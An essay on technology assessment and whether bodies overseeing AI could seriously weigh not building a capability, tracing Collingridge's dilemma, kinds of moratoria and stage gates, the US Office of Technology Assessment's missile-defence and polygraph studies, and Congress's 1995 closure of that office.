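# Whether AI governance bodies can seriously consider not building a capability: the record of technology assessment

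## Technology assessment and the decision whether to build

Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely effects and the options for dealing with it, done to inform a decision. It took shape in the United States in the late 1960s. Heyen, Friedewald and colleagues recount in *Assessing technological innovations* (2022) that until the middle of the century most people equated technical progress with social progress, but the atomic bomb, and then the damage from pesticides and pollution, made that harder to believe. In 1972 the US Congress founded the first public body for technology assessment, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), and several European parliaments later set up their own. EPTA, the European network of such bodies, now has 23 members.

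A technology assessment could in principle find that nobody should build the technology, or that nobody should build it yet. Whether assessment bodies can treat that as a real option depends on who requests the assessment, what they may put in their reports, and who acts on the result.

### Who asks, who answers and what comes out

Parliamentary technology assessment is assessment done by or for a legislature. According to EPTA's *Organisational rules*, the assessors may be a committee of members of parliament, a unit of the parliament's own staff, or an independent institute with a standing mandate. In the United States, members and committees of Congress now request assessments from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional audit agency, which began doing technology assessments in 2002. Congress uses the results to divide research money, draft laws or plan a national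 strategy.

A technology assessment produces a report, sometimes with a set of policy options, which are courses of action that the assessors describe and analyse without recommending them. GAO's *Technology Assessment Design Handbook* (2021) sets out a typical procedure, in which staff define a policy objective, gather evidence, list possible options, choose the dimensions for comparing them (cost, legal implications, time frames, unintended consequences) and present the comparison. The OTA often based its options on different sets of values, one leaning towards government intervention and another towards the market, as van den Ende, Mulder and colleagues describe in *Traditional and modern Technology Assessment* (1998).

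Whether an assessment considers not building a technology depends a good deal on how the policy options are framed. GAO defines these as actions that "may enhance benefits or mitigate challenges of a technology", which, read literally, takes the technology as given. But GAO also wants the policy objective to be free of bias for or against any course of action, so a team could still list "do not fund it" as an option. Teams may drop options early as beyond the scope of the study, so they can exclude the option of not building before anyone has analysed it, though GAO asks them to document what they left out.

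The technology assessment described so far is advisory, meaning that experts report to a legislature. Its early practitioners hoped to give politicians a wider range of options, and they rejected the notion that technology follows a path of its own. A participatory form became prominent in the 1980s, especially in Europe, after long public conflicts over nuclear energy and genetic engineering. In this form, citizens and affected groups deliberate so that decisions draw on a wider range of values and more local knowledge than experts alone can supply.

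Practitioners of constructive technology assessment try to change a technology's design while developers are still working on it, by bringing more people and concerns into the process. Van den Ende and colleagues give the example of a Dutch project on car recycling from around 1990. Car designers wanted new materials that would make cars lighter, but these made work harder for the firms that dismantled old cars and wanted materials they could reuse. The assessors brought the two groups into contact, and the design process changed. Nobody in that project had any reason to ask whether to make the car, but a habit of asking how to build a technology could keep assessors from asking whether to build it in cases where they should.

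### Five kinds of refusal

People who argue about "stopping" a technology often mean different things. Suppose a city council is considering software that would identify passers-by from its street cameras.

Non-development is a decision not to create a technology or capability, as when the council declines to pay for the software and nobody writes it. If the software exists, or the supplier could finish it, but the council keeps it switched off, that is non-deployment. The difference matters because a future council can turn on a finished system with a single vote.

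A moratorium is a halt that is meant to end on a set date or when a condition is met. The council might rule out the software for two years, or until an independent test shows that it makes no more errors with one group of residents than with another. A ban lasts until someone repeals it, and it may cover writing the software, using it, or both.

With a stage gate, the council lets the project begin but sets in advance a point at which it must stop unless a named body approves its continuation. The council might allow a six-month trial at one railway station, after which the cameras are switched off unless councillors vote to continue. If nobody acts, a stage gate ends the project, whereas the software may go into use by default when a two-year moratorium runs out. Some laws apply a similar rule, called default prohibition, to a whole class of activities, forbidding them all until they are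 expressly permitted.

Real disputes move between these categories. In the mid-1970s the biologist Paul Berg and colleagues called for a voluntary moratorium on research with recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genetic material from different organisms, until someone had assessed the risks. One of them later recalled that for certain experiments, "we didn't want to see them done at all". In February 1975 a conference of biologists at Asilomar, California, extended the moratorium and proposed safety rules, which became the basis of federal guidelines in June 1976. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, then held its own inquiry. Its review board met in public twice a week through that autumn, under threat of a complete ban if it could not agree on rules acceptable to the city council. The ban never came into force, but the threat of it made the negotiations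 matter. In February 1977 the council passed an ordinance with stricter requirements than the federal ones, and the research went ahead. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, which retells the story, concludes that voluntary moratoria by researchers have rarely if ever been enough.

### Collingridge's dilemma and the timing of a refusal

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, gave the standard statement of the difficulty of timing a refusal in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know that the harms exist or will exist, and must be able to change the technology to avoid them. These two conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, people can change a technology easily but do not know enough about its effects to justify doing so; "by the time these consequences are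 apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 its design and use were easy to alter, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the lead in petrol. By the time these problems were widely known, decades later, roads, suburbs and industries depended on the car as it was. Collingridge called this entrenchment. Technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one requires changing many others. Interests become entrenched too. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes how more groups gain a stake in keeping a technology as it spreads.

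A body that proposes not building a technology has to argue from effects that nobody has yet observed, against benefits that the technology's backers can describe in detail. If it waits for evidence, it loses the chance to refuse early, when refusing is easiest, and can only withdraw something that people have paid for and rely on.

Heyen and colleagues describe two German studies that bear on how hard forecasting is in practice. One reconstructed the growth of car use in West Germany from 1953 to 1973 and found that predictions could have been very accurate, because the United States had gone through a comparable change between 1919 and 1939. But that study was done in hindsight, and few new technologies have such a close precedent. In the other, a forward-looking study of solar energy, the researchers recorded their doubts as they worked. Of their 137 critical notes, 47 concerned missing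 data, methods or knowledge, 45 concerned time and budget, and only 20 concerned the limits of forecasting itself. These counts don't measure how serious each problem was, but they suggest that part of the ignorance Collingridge treated as unavoidable depends on how much time and money assessors get.

Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. He advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where a mistake can be found quickly and cheaply, does little damage, and can be fixed at little expense. In practice this means keeping several technical options open, choosing those with low fixed costs when the cost of a remedy is unknown, and being wary of projects with long lead times, very large units and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power. A moratorium or a stage gate looks attractive by this standard because a later vote can undo it. Outright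 refusal often does well too, since a council that has declined to buy the camera software can change its mind next year. But refusal is not always easy to correct. If the refused project was a medical treatment, a later vote will not help the patients who went without it.

The philosopher Marvin Croy argued in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996) that the advice to keep decisions correctable requires some of the foresight that Collingridge said was unavailable. Correctability costs money, and someone has to decide how much to spend. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring it. Croy also pointed out that when a problem is urgent, as with the search for an AIDS treatment, a less flexible path may be the reasonable choice. His answer was that ignorance comes in degrees. The effects of the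 electric car in 1990 were far easier to forecast than those of the first cars, and developers can at least keep some correctable options among those they pursue.

This seems right, and the record since 1980 supports it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that governments have managed technological risks fairly well when a new technology does harm through a familiar mechanism, such as a known pollutant; when engineers can build precaution into equipment and routines, as in civil aviation; and when the risk comes from the research itself rather than later use. They have done worse with unfamiliar mechanisms, with risks that depend on how people and institutions respond, and with diffuse, loosely defined capabilities. So the dilemma is a strong tendency with known exceptions, and an assessor can ask early whether a given technology is one of them.

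Armin Grunwald observes in *Technology assessment* that people can usually tell what a technology is for even when its consequences are hard to predict. They can argue about whether crewed space flight is worth doing, for example, without forecasting its side effects. People can therefore reject a technology early because of its purpose, without waiting for evidence of harm, but they need agreement, or at least a majority, about that purpose.

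### Technologies that nobody built

*Paths Untaken* (Matthijs Maas, Verfassungsblog, 2022) collects cases that weaken the common argument that refusal is pointless because someone will build anything that promises an advantage. States undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust. Cost and worries about risk ended work on nuclear-powered aircraft, and a Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early plan for something like an internet. People at the time had thought many of these technologies were inevitable.

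The list needs careful handling because the cases on it have very different causes. For centuries English investors stayed away from mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Bureaucratic infighting delayed India's nuclear weapons programme. In other cases decision-makers judged the technology too expensive or redundant. Maas estimates that concern about risk, treaty commitments or public pressure was the real reason in only a few cases, and the essay names no technology assessment body behind any of them.

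Maas thinks the survey undercounts restraint, because unbuilt technologies leave few records and people later assume that they would never have worked. When Congress created the OTA, the magazine Resources made a similar point about drug companies, saying that they discard many substances for every one they adopt and that no one keeps count. That is plausible, but the survey also does not count the comparable technologies that went ahead, so it cannot give a rate of restraint. It refutes the claim that promising technologies always get built, but it does not show how often an informed public decision stops one.

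### Four conditions for serious consideration

Counting refusals would be a poor way to judge assessment bodies, since in many cases building the technology was the right decision. The yardstick here is whether a body could consider refusal seriously. It has four conditions, which are not an established standard in the field:

1. The option can be raised. Neither the client's question nor the scope of the study rules it out beforehand.
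2. The assessors analyse it as carefully as the other options, with its costs, its legal basis and its side effects, and do not leave it as a line at the end.
3. Someone has authority to adopt it. The aim of technology assessment, in the definition that EPTA's *What is Technology Assessment?* gives, is to contribute to public and political opinion. A parliament, funder, regulator or company board has to be able to act on the result.
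4. The body survives having raised it, with its budget and independence intact.

A body that properly studies the option of not building meets the test even if it then recommends building. The fourth condition is the hardest for outsiders to judge, because a body can also survive by never raising that option.

### Why the question now concerns AI

Deciding whether to build is harder with AI. An AI capability is anything a system can do, whether or not its developer intended it, which weakens Grunwald's approach of judging a technology by its purposes. The problem is greatest with frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. Maas notes that AI also lacks several features that favoured restraint in other technologies, such as a single owner and a long development period without profitable products. The question has still reached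 legislatures. EPTA's German member is studying the potential and risks of AI agents, and in the United States the Sanders–Casar bill of 2026 has put before Congress the idea of a public body with the power to stop AI development.

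## What the US Office of Technology Assessment did with the option of not building

Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, the year before it created the OTA. Its members were also fighting the Nixon administration over a system for shooting down nuclear missiles. Kellman (1974), in *Assessing Technology for Policy Makers*, traces the interest in technology assessment to disputes like these. Opponents of a project tried to forecast its consequences, and sometimes got it changed or rejected. But its supporters usually had better access to experts, and members of Congress had to judge between the two sides with little technical knowledge of their own. The agencies that held the data answered to the president and were becoming less willing to share it. So Congress could already refuse a technology by withholding money, but it had no analysts of its own to help it decide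 when to use that power.

Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat who chaired a House subcommittee on science, was the new office's main sponsor and later its first director. *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (Kunkle 1995) quotes him telling the House in 1970 that people had to learn when to use technology and also "how and when not to apply it". Daddario expected better technology to repair much of the damage technology had caused, but his phrase left room for refusal, and critics noticed. Larry Ruff, an economist at the University of California at San Diego, told the subcommittee that no committee could work out a technology's effects even in hindsight, and that Congress should charge polluters a fee instead. Other critics called the idea "technology arrestment". According to *Science and Congress* in The New Atlantis, some scientists worried that Congress would try to micromanage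 their research.

Daddario replied that regulation was "exactly what we do not intend to do". By the time the House debated the bill in February 1972, its sponsors were presenting the office mainly as a source of information that would help Congress stand up to the executive branch. Marvin Esch, a Republican supporter, assured the House that the office would not recommend what course Congress should follow, which meant it would not tell Congress to stop anything.

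### What the 1972 Act allowed

In *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972*, Hahn and Chalk (1972) explained the new law to members of Congress two months after President Nixon signed it. The Act gave the office eight functions. Most concerned effects. Staff were to identify a technology's impacts, trace causes where possible, compare the impacts of different methods and programmes, and point out where more research was needed. Two functions required the office to identify "alternative technological methods of implementing specific programs" and "alternative programs for achieving requisite goals".

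The first of these functions was to find other ways to carry out a given programme. The second was to find other ways to achieve a given goal, so staff could consider dropping the programme. Had the office existed in time to study the supersonic airliner, its staff could have compared the aircraft with other ways of making travel faster, and so studied the option of not building it. Neither function required staff to ask whether the goal was worth pursuing, but nothing in the list forbade it, and it is hard to estimate a technology's impacts without considering what would happen if nobody built it.

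Kellman reports that nearly all writers on technology assessment feared rule by experts, so they wanted elected representatives to make the underlying political decisions before assessment began. On that view, Congress would decide whether to have a technology before the assessors studied it. Kellman objected that a legislature should not make its most important choices in ignorance, and that some assessment had to come first.

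Congress kept the office under close control. An early version of the bill would have put presidential appointees on its governing board. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, argued that the president would then run the office, and the House voted 29 to 19 for a board of members of Congress. The final Act gave the board six senators and six representatives, three from each party in each chamber, and a nonvoting director. Any committee chair could request a study, including on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. The board could also start one, as could the director after consulting the board.

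Hahn and Chalk, who worked for the Congressional Research Service, a research agency of Congress, also wrote that assessment "is not a determination that a technology should or should not be employed", nor a mechanism for halting or slowing a technology's development. On one reading, assessors were to inform Congress, which would then decide. An office that worked this way could still analyse in depth the option of not building a technology. But the statement was also a reply to people who feared "technology arrestment", and a cautious manager could take it as a reason to leave that option out.

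The Act let the board report a recommendation if a majority of its members agreed, and Hahn and Chalk expected the office to send its analysis to the requesting committee "with or without recommendation". The board had twelve voting members, split evenly by party, so a majority required seven votes and neither party could pass a recommendation alone.

In practice the office's reports gave policy options. The New Atlantis describes this as the only way to keep the trust of a bipartisan board and of outsiders who disagreed with one another. Members of Congress also guarded their own authority. At the first joint meeting of the board and its outside advisers, the vice-chairman, Charles Mosher, warned that Congress "would immediately rebel" at any sign of the office making policy. One leading congressman, however, complained of getting a list of options when Congress needed "clear strategic advice".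 Giving options let staff include not building without having to defend it, but they were not required to include it.

### Carter's case against a perfect missile defence

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan called for research into defences that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". This became the Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics called "Star Wars". The OTA hired the physicist Ashton Carter, a former employee, to study the programme's most novel part: lasers, particle beams and other weapons meant to destroy Soviet missiles in the first minutes after launch.

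Carter (1984), in *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, concluded that the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defence was "so remote" that the public should not count on it and national policy should not be based on it. Carter set the threshold for a near-perfect defence at 100 megatons of nuclear explosives getting through, about 1 per cent of the Soviet arsenal. This threshold was generous to the defence, since Carter estimated that 5 megatons on the ten largest American cities could kill several million people.

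Four arguments led to the conclusion. The first was about cost, which Carter illustrated with a simple case. An attacker has ten warheads, and the defender has ten missile silos but needs to save only one. The attacker sends one warhead to each silo, the defender picks a silo to protect at the last moment, and a single interceptor is enough. If the defender must instead save all of ten cities, each city needs ten interceptors, because the attacker can aim all ten warheads at any one of them. The total is then 100 interceptors. If the attacker doubles its warheads, the defender must buy one more interceptor for the silos but another 100 for the cities.

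Carter's second argument was that every proposed defence already had a known countermeasure. The Soviet Union could generally carry these out with existing technology, whereas nobody could yet build the defences. For example, studies for the Defense Department showed that a missile about the size of the American MX, which took three minutes to burn out, could do so in under a minute if it carried a quarter less payload, leaving the space weapons very little time to hit it. The third argument was that the Soviet Union could retarget its remaining missiles to do the most damage to cities. The fourth was that missile defence would not stop bombers, cruise missiles or bombs smuggled in by ship.

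Collingridge's dilemma would suggest that 1984 was too early for such a firm judgement, since most of the weapons existed only on paper. Carter admitted that the judgement could not be proved. He relied instead on general features of the task that were unlikely to change, above all that the system would face an opponent determined to defeat it. Supporters of the programme liked to compare it to the atomic bomb and the moon landings, which sceptics had also doubted. Carter answered that engineers on those projects had worked against fixed laws of nature, not against an opponent looking for ways to sabotage the design. This seems to be the strongest part of the paper, and it shows that an assessor can sometimes reject a goal without forecasting how the technology will develop.

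But Carter did not extend this judgement to less ambitious defences, whose wisdom he left open and called "controversial". He weighed several possible aims for them, such as protecting American missile silos, against side effects that included a Soviet defence in response, the loss of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, and the money taken from other forces. He also warned that moving from a near-total ban to deployment was probably irreversible, because removing defences later would be much harder than never deploying them. This warning is close to Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, and it was a reason not to deploy even a limited defence that might work.

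### The attempt to have the paper withdrawn

Senators Larry Pressler, a Republican, and Paul Tsongas, a Democrat, requested the paper's publication, and Pressler released it on 24 April 1984. On 4 June the deputy secretary of defense, William Taft, asked the OTA to withdraw it. The OTA's director, John Gibbons, sent the paper and the Pentagon's criticisms to three outside experts. They praised the paper and advised against withdrawing it, and Gibbons kept it in print.

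The fullest account of the dispute comes from an opponent of the paper. In *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, Warner (1984) charged that some of the office's staff had prioritised discrediting the president's programme over balanced analysis. Carter had co-chaired a forum for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed the programme. Warner also said that the paper disclosed sensitive information and had gone through only an informal security check, and that all three outside reviewers were unsympathetic to missile defence.

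Some of these charges are weaker than others. Warner names three groups of experts who found technical faults but describes none of them, so the article gives readers no reason to doubt Carter's reasoning. The security charge rested partly on a weapons laboratory scientist's claim that the paper contained unpublished ideas. Carter wrote that the physics was well known and that much of it had been under discussion for 20 years. Kunkle reports that the accusation did not hold up.

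The complaint about the reviewers is stronger, though Warner missed the better evidence for it. Warner cites a newspaper article as proof that one reviewer, the physicist Charles Townes, opposed the programme. Carter quotes the same article, in which Townes called a perfect defence "quite impractical", but also describes Townes as a frequent adviser to the secretary of defense, which makes him an unlikely hostile outsider. Carter thanks another reviewer, the retired general Glenn Kent, for his help with the paper. Kent may well have been fair, but an office accused of bias needed a reviewer with no connection to the work.

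Carter's paper, the office's bluntest judgement against a technology, reached Congress without needing approval from the evenly split board. Full assessments needed the board's approval both to begin and to be published, but Carter's was a "background paper", which did not. According to Warner, it cost $29,700, just under the $30,000 that the director could spend without asking the board. Warner wanted to require board approval for every publication. Under that rule, a paper so unwelcome to the administration might never have come out.

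Warner did not ask Congress to abolish the office, and he judged its quality controls about as good as those of Congress's other research agencies. But according to the article, Senator Ted Stevens, a Republican on the board, warned a month before the paper came out that by taking on such partisan subjects Gibbons might be "setting the stage for the destruction" of the office.

### How the later reports treated not deploying

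The Office's full assessment, *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985), was more cautious. Its advisory panel included both Carter and Frederick Seitz, a physicist who had signed a letter criticising Carter's paper. Staff wrote that they wanted to clarify the debate and would not try to settle it.

By 1985 the question had also changed from total to partial defence. In March 1983 the secretary of defense had spoken of a defence that would be "thoroughly reliable and total", the goal that Carter found so remote. By 1985 the OTA's staff had concluded that protecting the whole population against a determined Soviet attack did not appear to be a goal of the programme. Officials now talked of strengthening deterrence and negotiating large cuts in missiles. Carter's firm refusal therefore no longer applied to the administration's stated aims, and Congress needed an analysis of partial defences.

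For the 1985 report, staff compared five levels of missile defence, from no additional defence to a system so capable that the Soviet Union could not be confident of destroying any American city. They started with not deploying and gave the arguments for and against it. The argument against was that Soviet missiles could, by the Pentagon's estimate, destroy 80 per cent of America's Minuteman missiles in their silos, which might tempt Soviet leaders to strike first in a crisis. The argument for was that thousands of American warheads on submarines and bombers would survive to retaliate. Staff then asked whether each level of defence would improve matters. They found that a middling level on both sides could be extremely dangerous, because each side might calculate that striking first would weaken the other's retaliation enough for its own defences to cope. They also listed six criteria for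 deciding on deployment, including cost, feasibility and the effect on stability in a crisis.

OTA staff carefully analyzed non-deployment as an option in its own right. They identified its risks and measured the alternatives against it.

The report treated research differently. Staff set out five possible research programmes: the administration's own, two that aimed at earlier deployment, and two with much less money and urgency. None of them stopped research. Staff explained that there was "general agreement that these technologies merit investigation" and that the Soviet Union was doing similar work. That may have accurately described opinion in Congress, but without the option of non-development, readers could not tell from the five programmes what the country would lose and save by ending the research.

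Staff warned that as research spending grew, more people would have an interest in moving on to testing and then deployment. To keep research from leading to deployment by default, they wrote, there had to be a threshold that took "a positive decision—not merely the lack of a negative one" to cross. The missile defence treaty supplied such a threshold, because it banned the development and testing of most of the new systems. The office advised that the criteria for crossing it would be easier to set before research had grown for several more years. This threshold was a stage gate, in the terms used here, and it is probably the most useful idea in the office's report for anyone who wants to allow research but keep the option of refusing what it produces.

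The third report, the Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988), went further into the technical questions. According to The New Atlantis, the classified version ran to about 900 pages and concluded that the system could at best destroy "a modest fraction" of incoming Soviet missiles. Democrats used the report to argue for scaling the programme back. Many Republicans resented all three reports, and this counted against the office when Congress closed it in 1995.

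The Congressional Research Service, another of Congress's research agencies, was more direct about the choice. Its brief on the first phase of deployment listed three options for Congress: to support the plan, to modify it, or to "stop or slow" its development. So congressional staff could list stopping as an option without recommending it.

### The lie detector

The office issued about 750 publications, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), and few caused nearly as much trouble as its work on missile defence. In 1983 a congressional committee requested a study of the polygraph, or lie detector, and that study helped to restrict the technology.

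Staff reviewed the existing research on how well polygraph tests work, without doing experiments of their own, and found that it depended on the use. In criminal investigations the tests detected deception better than chance, but with error rates that could be significant. For screening employees, the office found no scientific evidence that they were valid. In 1988 Congress passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act, which strictly limited employers' use of the tests. According to The New Atlantis, the law was based "in no small part" on the study. The law came five years after the study, so other influences must have mattered too, but it follows the study's distinction between uses.

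Refusal was easier here than with missile defence. The polygraph already existed, so staff could examine results instead of arguing from general principles about a future system. The question was also narrow. Once Congress knew that a screening test did not work, it needed little further argument to stop employers from relying on it, and the office never had to recommend a ban. With missile defence, even complete agreement about the technology would have left members divided over nuclear strategy and how far to trust the Soviet Union.

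The comparison also shows the limits of the polygraph as a precedent for not building a capability. Congress restricted the use of a device that employers had already adopted, and did not prevent anyone from developing one. Collingridge would have expected refusal to be harder at that stage, but the polygraph had not become entrenched in the way that cars had, because employers who gave up the tests could go back to interviews and references.

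### Judging the office on the first three conditions

Staff could raise the option of not building only when the people who controlled the agenda let them. Kunkle argues that the original idea was for leading scientists and engineers to watch new technologies and judge whether to pursue them. But the board wanted answers to questions that committees had already asked, and it soon pushed the outside advisers aside. In the late 1970s the second director, Russell Peterson, consulted more than 5,000 people outside the office and drew up a list of priorities for long-range studies. Senator Orrin Hatch objected to a proposed study of population growth that discussed contraception, and Peterson left in 1979 after less than a year and a half. His successor, Gibbons, tied the work more closely to what committees wanted. This made the office safer and better respected, but it also made the office unlikely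 to bring up refusing a technology unless a powerful member of Congress was interested in doing so.

Kunkle adds that the office largely avoided contentious subjects after 1984. That may be right about its general caution, but the office returned to the most contentious subject, missile defence, in its reports of 1985 and 1988.

When the office considered refusal, it analysed the option well for deployment and use, as in the 1985 report and the polygraph study. Its record on development is weaker, because its most thorough policy study of missile defence left out the option of ending research. One omission does not prove a general habit across 750 publications, but it does show that staff who could analyse refusal could still exclude it at the research stage, when Collingridge thought control was easiest.

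The office could not stop a technology itself, but it worked for Congress, which could, so a lack of authority was not the problem. Congress had ended the airliner by refusing to pay for it, and it restricted the polygraph by law. It also acted on smaller findings. In 1994 the office examined a plan to spend more than $1 billion on new computers for the Social Security Administration, which pays state pensions, and judged it sound but not well enough thought through. Congress used the office's options to save several hundred million dollars. Still, the Act made assessments only "one factor" in Congress's decisions, and members were free to ignore them.

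## Why Congress closed the office in 1995, and the attempts to bring it back

In November 1994 Republicans won majorities in both chambers of Congress, taking the House for the first time in forty years. They had campaigned on the Contract With America, a manifesto for smaller government, and Kunkle reports that their leaders soon announced a plan to eliminate the OTA as part of that programme. The office was small, with a budget of $21.3 million in 1995, up from $2 million in 1974, according to the Congressional Research Service. The law limited it to 143 staff, though budget documents list 197 for 1994, a figure that probably includes contractors.

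### The votes of 1995

Ron Packard, a California Republican, chaired the House subcommittee that wrote the yearly budget for Congress and its agencies. The bill he brought to the floor on 21 June 1995 cut $155 million from the previous year's total and gave the OTA no money. The committee wrote in its report that the Congressional Research Service (CRS) or GAO could do any of the office's work that Congress still needed.

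Vic Fazio, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, proposed restoring $18.6 million. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican who chaired the OTA's board, offered a cheaper substitute. It would abolish the office as a separate agency and move its work to the CRS, with $15 million taken from the Library of Congress, the CRS's parent body. Henry Hyde, an Illinois Republican, told the House that this plan would cut 50 of the office's 190 jobs but keep its function. Packard objected that the Library would lose 306 employees and a quarter of its cataloguing.

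The CRS's history of the office says that the amendment "was not passed", but the Congressional Record (1995), the official transcript of debates, gives a fuller account. The House first voted 228 to 201 to replace Fazio's version with Houghton's. It then voted 214 to 213 against adding Houghton's version to the bill. Democrats protested that the chair had closed the vote while two of their members were standing at the front of the chamber with their voting cards out, which the chair denied.

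Republican leaders insisted that the vote had been proper but agreed to set it aside, partly because Republicans who had backed Houghton also felt cheated, according to *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995), a bulletin of the American Institute of Physics (AIP). The House voted again on 22 June, and the Congressional Record's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996* (1995) gives the result as 220 to 204 in favour. The amendment therefore passed, and the CRS's statement is true only of the cancelled vote.

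In the Senate, the office faced a hostile subcommittee chairman, Connie Mack of Florida, and a Republican caucus that had already endorsed abolishing it. The Senate's appropriations committee also rejected the House plan to merge the OTA with the CRS, saying the two worked so differently that a merger would "substantially harm" the CRS. On 20 July, Ernest Hollings, a South Carolina Democrat, proposed an amendment to save the office, but the Senate set it aside by 54 votes to 45, according to *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995) by COSSA, an association of social science bodies. Sternberg's *Congressional Decision To Disband OTA Prompts Dire Warnings From Supporters* reports that on 27 July negotiators from the two chambers agreed on a text that closed the office. COSSA wrote that the negotiators shared the view of Harry Reid, a Nevada Democrat, that the OTA was "a luxury".

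The House approved the common text by 305 votes to 101 on 6 September, and the Senate approved it by 94 to 4 on 22 September, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes (for the House, *104th Congress > House > Vote 624*, 1995). Members had to accept or reject the whole budget for Congress without amending it, so these large majorities do not measure opinion of the OTA.

The office closed on 29 September, according to Houghton's tribute to its staff, *In Memoriam* (1995). Four days later President Clinton vetoed the bill that set Congress's own budget. He called it "a disciplined bill" and objected only that Congress had finished its own budget before everyone else's, not that the office had closed. Congress passed an identical bill within a month, and Clinton signed it on 19 November.

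The cost of closing the office is uncertain. The Congressional Record (1995) for 6 September gives $6.1 million for an orderly shutdown, including severance pay, while the CRS says the office received $3.6 million for 1996. The difference may be unspent money from earlier years, which Congress had sometimes let the office carry over.

### A cut meant as a symbol

By Packard's figures, the House bill for Congress and its agencies came to 0.12 per cent of federal spending, which puts the OTA at about $1.50 of every $100,000 the government spent. Few people could have thought that closing it would do much for the deficit, and Packard's prepared remarks called the bill "an important occasion in a symbolic sense". Just before the vote on Houghton's plan, he told members they were deciding whether they had "a serious commitment to downsizing our own agencies".

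The leaders' choices fit this explanation well. The bill was about $26 million below the limit the appropriations committee had set, so Congress could have kept the whole office without exceeding that limit. Fazio pointed out that moving the staff into a federal building would save $2 million a year in rent. Houghton's plan would have saved about $7 million. Packard rejected both amendments and told the House that the Speaker, Newt Gingrich, strongly opposed Houghton's. A smaller office should have been an acceptable compromise if the main aim was to save money, but it was less useful to a party that wanted to show voters it had closed an agency. Outside supporters saw the bill the same way. *Pay Freeze and Staff Cuts Needed to Perfect Reformist Legislative Appropriation Bill* (Greenberg, 1995), written for the Heritage Foundation, praised the bill's "abolition of unnecessary offices and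 functions" two days before the debate.

The timing also fits, since the decision came within months of the change of majority. But the wish for a symbol does not explain why Congress chose the OTA. The House bill cut the GAO by 15 per cent, to $393 million, and did not cut the CRS at all.

### Duplication and delay

Packard's stated reason for closing the office was that the CRS and GAO both had science staff who could "do the same thing as OTA". Kunkle found that members had raised this complaint about duplication while they were still debating whether to create the OTA. In 1979 Senator Jim Sasser, a Democrat, told the office's managers that he kept hearing it from colleagues. Congress had heard the complaint for more than two decades while raising the office's budget, so the complaint alone can't explain why the office closed in 1995.

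The Senate committee's objection to the merger also undercuts the charge of duplication, because the OTA could hardly have duplicated the CRS if their methods were too different to combine. The House committee expected other agencies to take over any essential work, but it proposed no extra money for the CRS and a large cut for GAO, which did not produce a technology assessment until 2002. Senator Daniel Inouye, a Hawaii Democrat, had warned of this in July 1995, describing GAO as an organisation of "auditors and accountants, not scientists".

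The complaint about slowness was more justified. The office usually took 18 months to two years to finish a full study, and each Congress lasts only two years. A committee chair who asked for a study early in a Congress could receive it after the vote it was meant to inform. Robert Walker, a former Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, wrote in 2001 that too many reports "came well after the decisions had been made".

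Staff did try to help sooner, with briefings, testimony and interim papers. Michael Oxley, an Ohio Republican on the OTA's board, gave the House an example. In September 1994 he had asked what it would cost telephone companies to let the police tap new digital equipment, because the companies and the FBI had offered widely different figures. By June 1995 he had preliminary results and expected the full report within a month. The study would take about ten months in all, which was fast for the office but still slow for a legislature.

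The office's slowness was a good reason to reform it, and probably lost it supporters. But the new majority preferred to close the office, even though Fazio had invited them to "reform it, to mold it" and Houghton's plan would have given them the chance.

### The charge of bias

Republicans had accused the office of partisanship for fifteen years. In *Fat City* (1980), a book about government waste, the journalist Donald Lambro wrote that the office's studies focused on the concerns of Senator Edward Kennedy, a leading Democrat, and always agreed with him. Lambro also called the work duplicative and "frequently shoddy". The dispute over missile defence began in 1984, and in 1988 Senator Jesse Helms, a Republican, called the office's work on the subject "both pernicious and distorted".

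Those quarrels do not seem to have done the office serious damage, judging by its budget. Congress raised the limit on its staff from 139 to 143 for the 1985 budget year, which began six months after Carter's paper came out. Adjusted for inflation, its funding peaked in 1992, four years after Helms's attack. Republicans held the Senate from 1981 until the start of 1987 and could have pressed for deep cuts then.

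One weakness of this evidence is that Democrats controlled the House until 1995, so some Republicans may have wanted to close the office for years without having the votes. Their actions once they had the votes are more informative, and they were divided. In the House, eight Republicans, including the prominent conservative Hyde, spoke or submitted statements in the office's defence. Packard, who led the case against it, said that it had "done a good job" and employed "good, solid professionals". Even Senator Ted Stevens, who had given the 1984 warning, worked with Houghton and Fazio to fund it in 1995, according to the office's own farewell publication.

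The charge of bias may have mattered more after the office closed. In 2004, The New Atlantis called it the main reason Republicans opposed bringing the office back. Most of the other complaints no longer applied by then, since Congress could design a new office to be faster or cheaper, but members who distrusted the old office had no reason to want another.

### Few users, and Bimber's argument about neutrality

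Ordinary members of Congress could not request studies from the OTA, because its creators wanted to keep it from being swamped. The CRS answered questions from any member, so all 535 had a personal reason to protect it. The OTA depended mainly on committee chairs and their staff. The 1994 election replaced every committee chair in the House, and the new majority cut committee staff by a third, so the office lost many of the people who knew its work best. This seems the most likely reason that a Congress looking for an agency to close chose the OTA.

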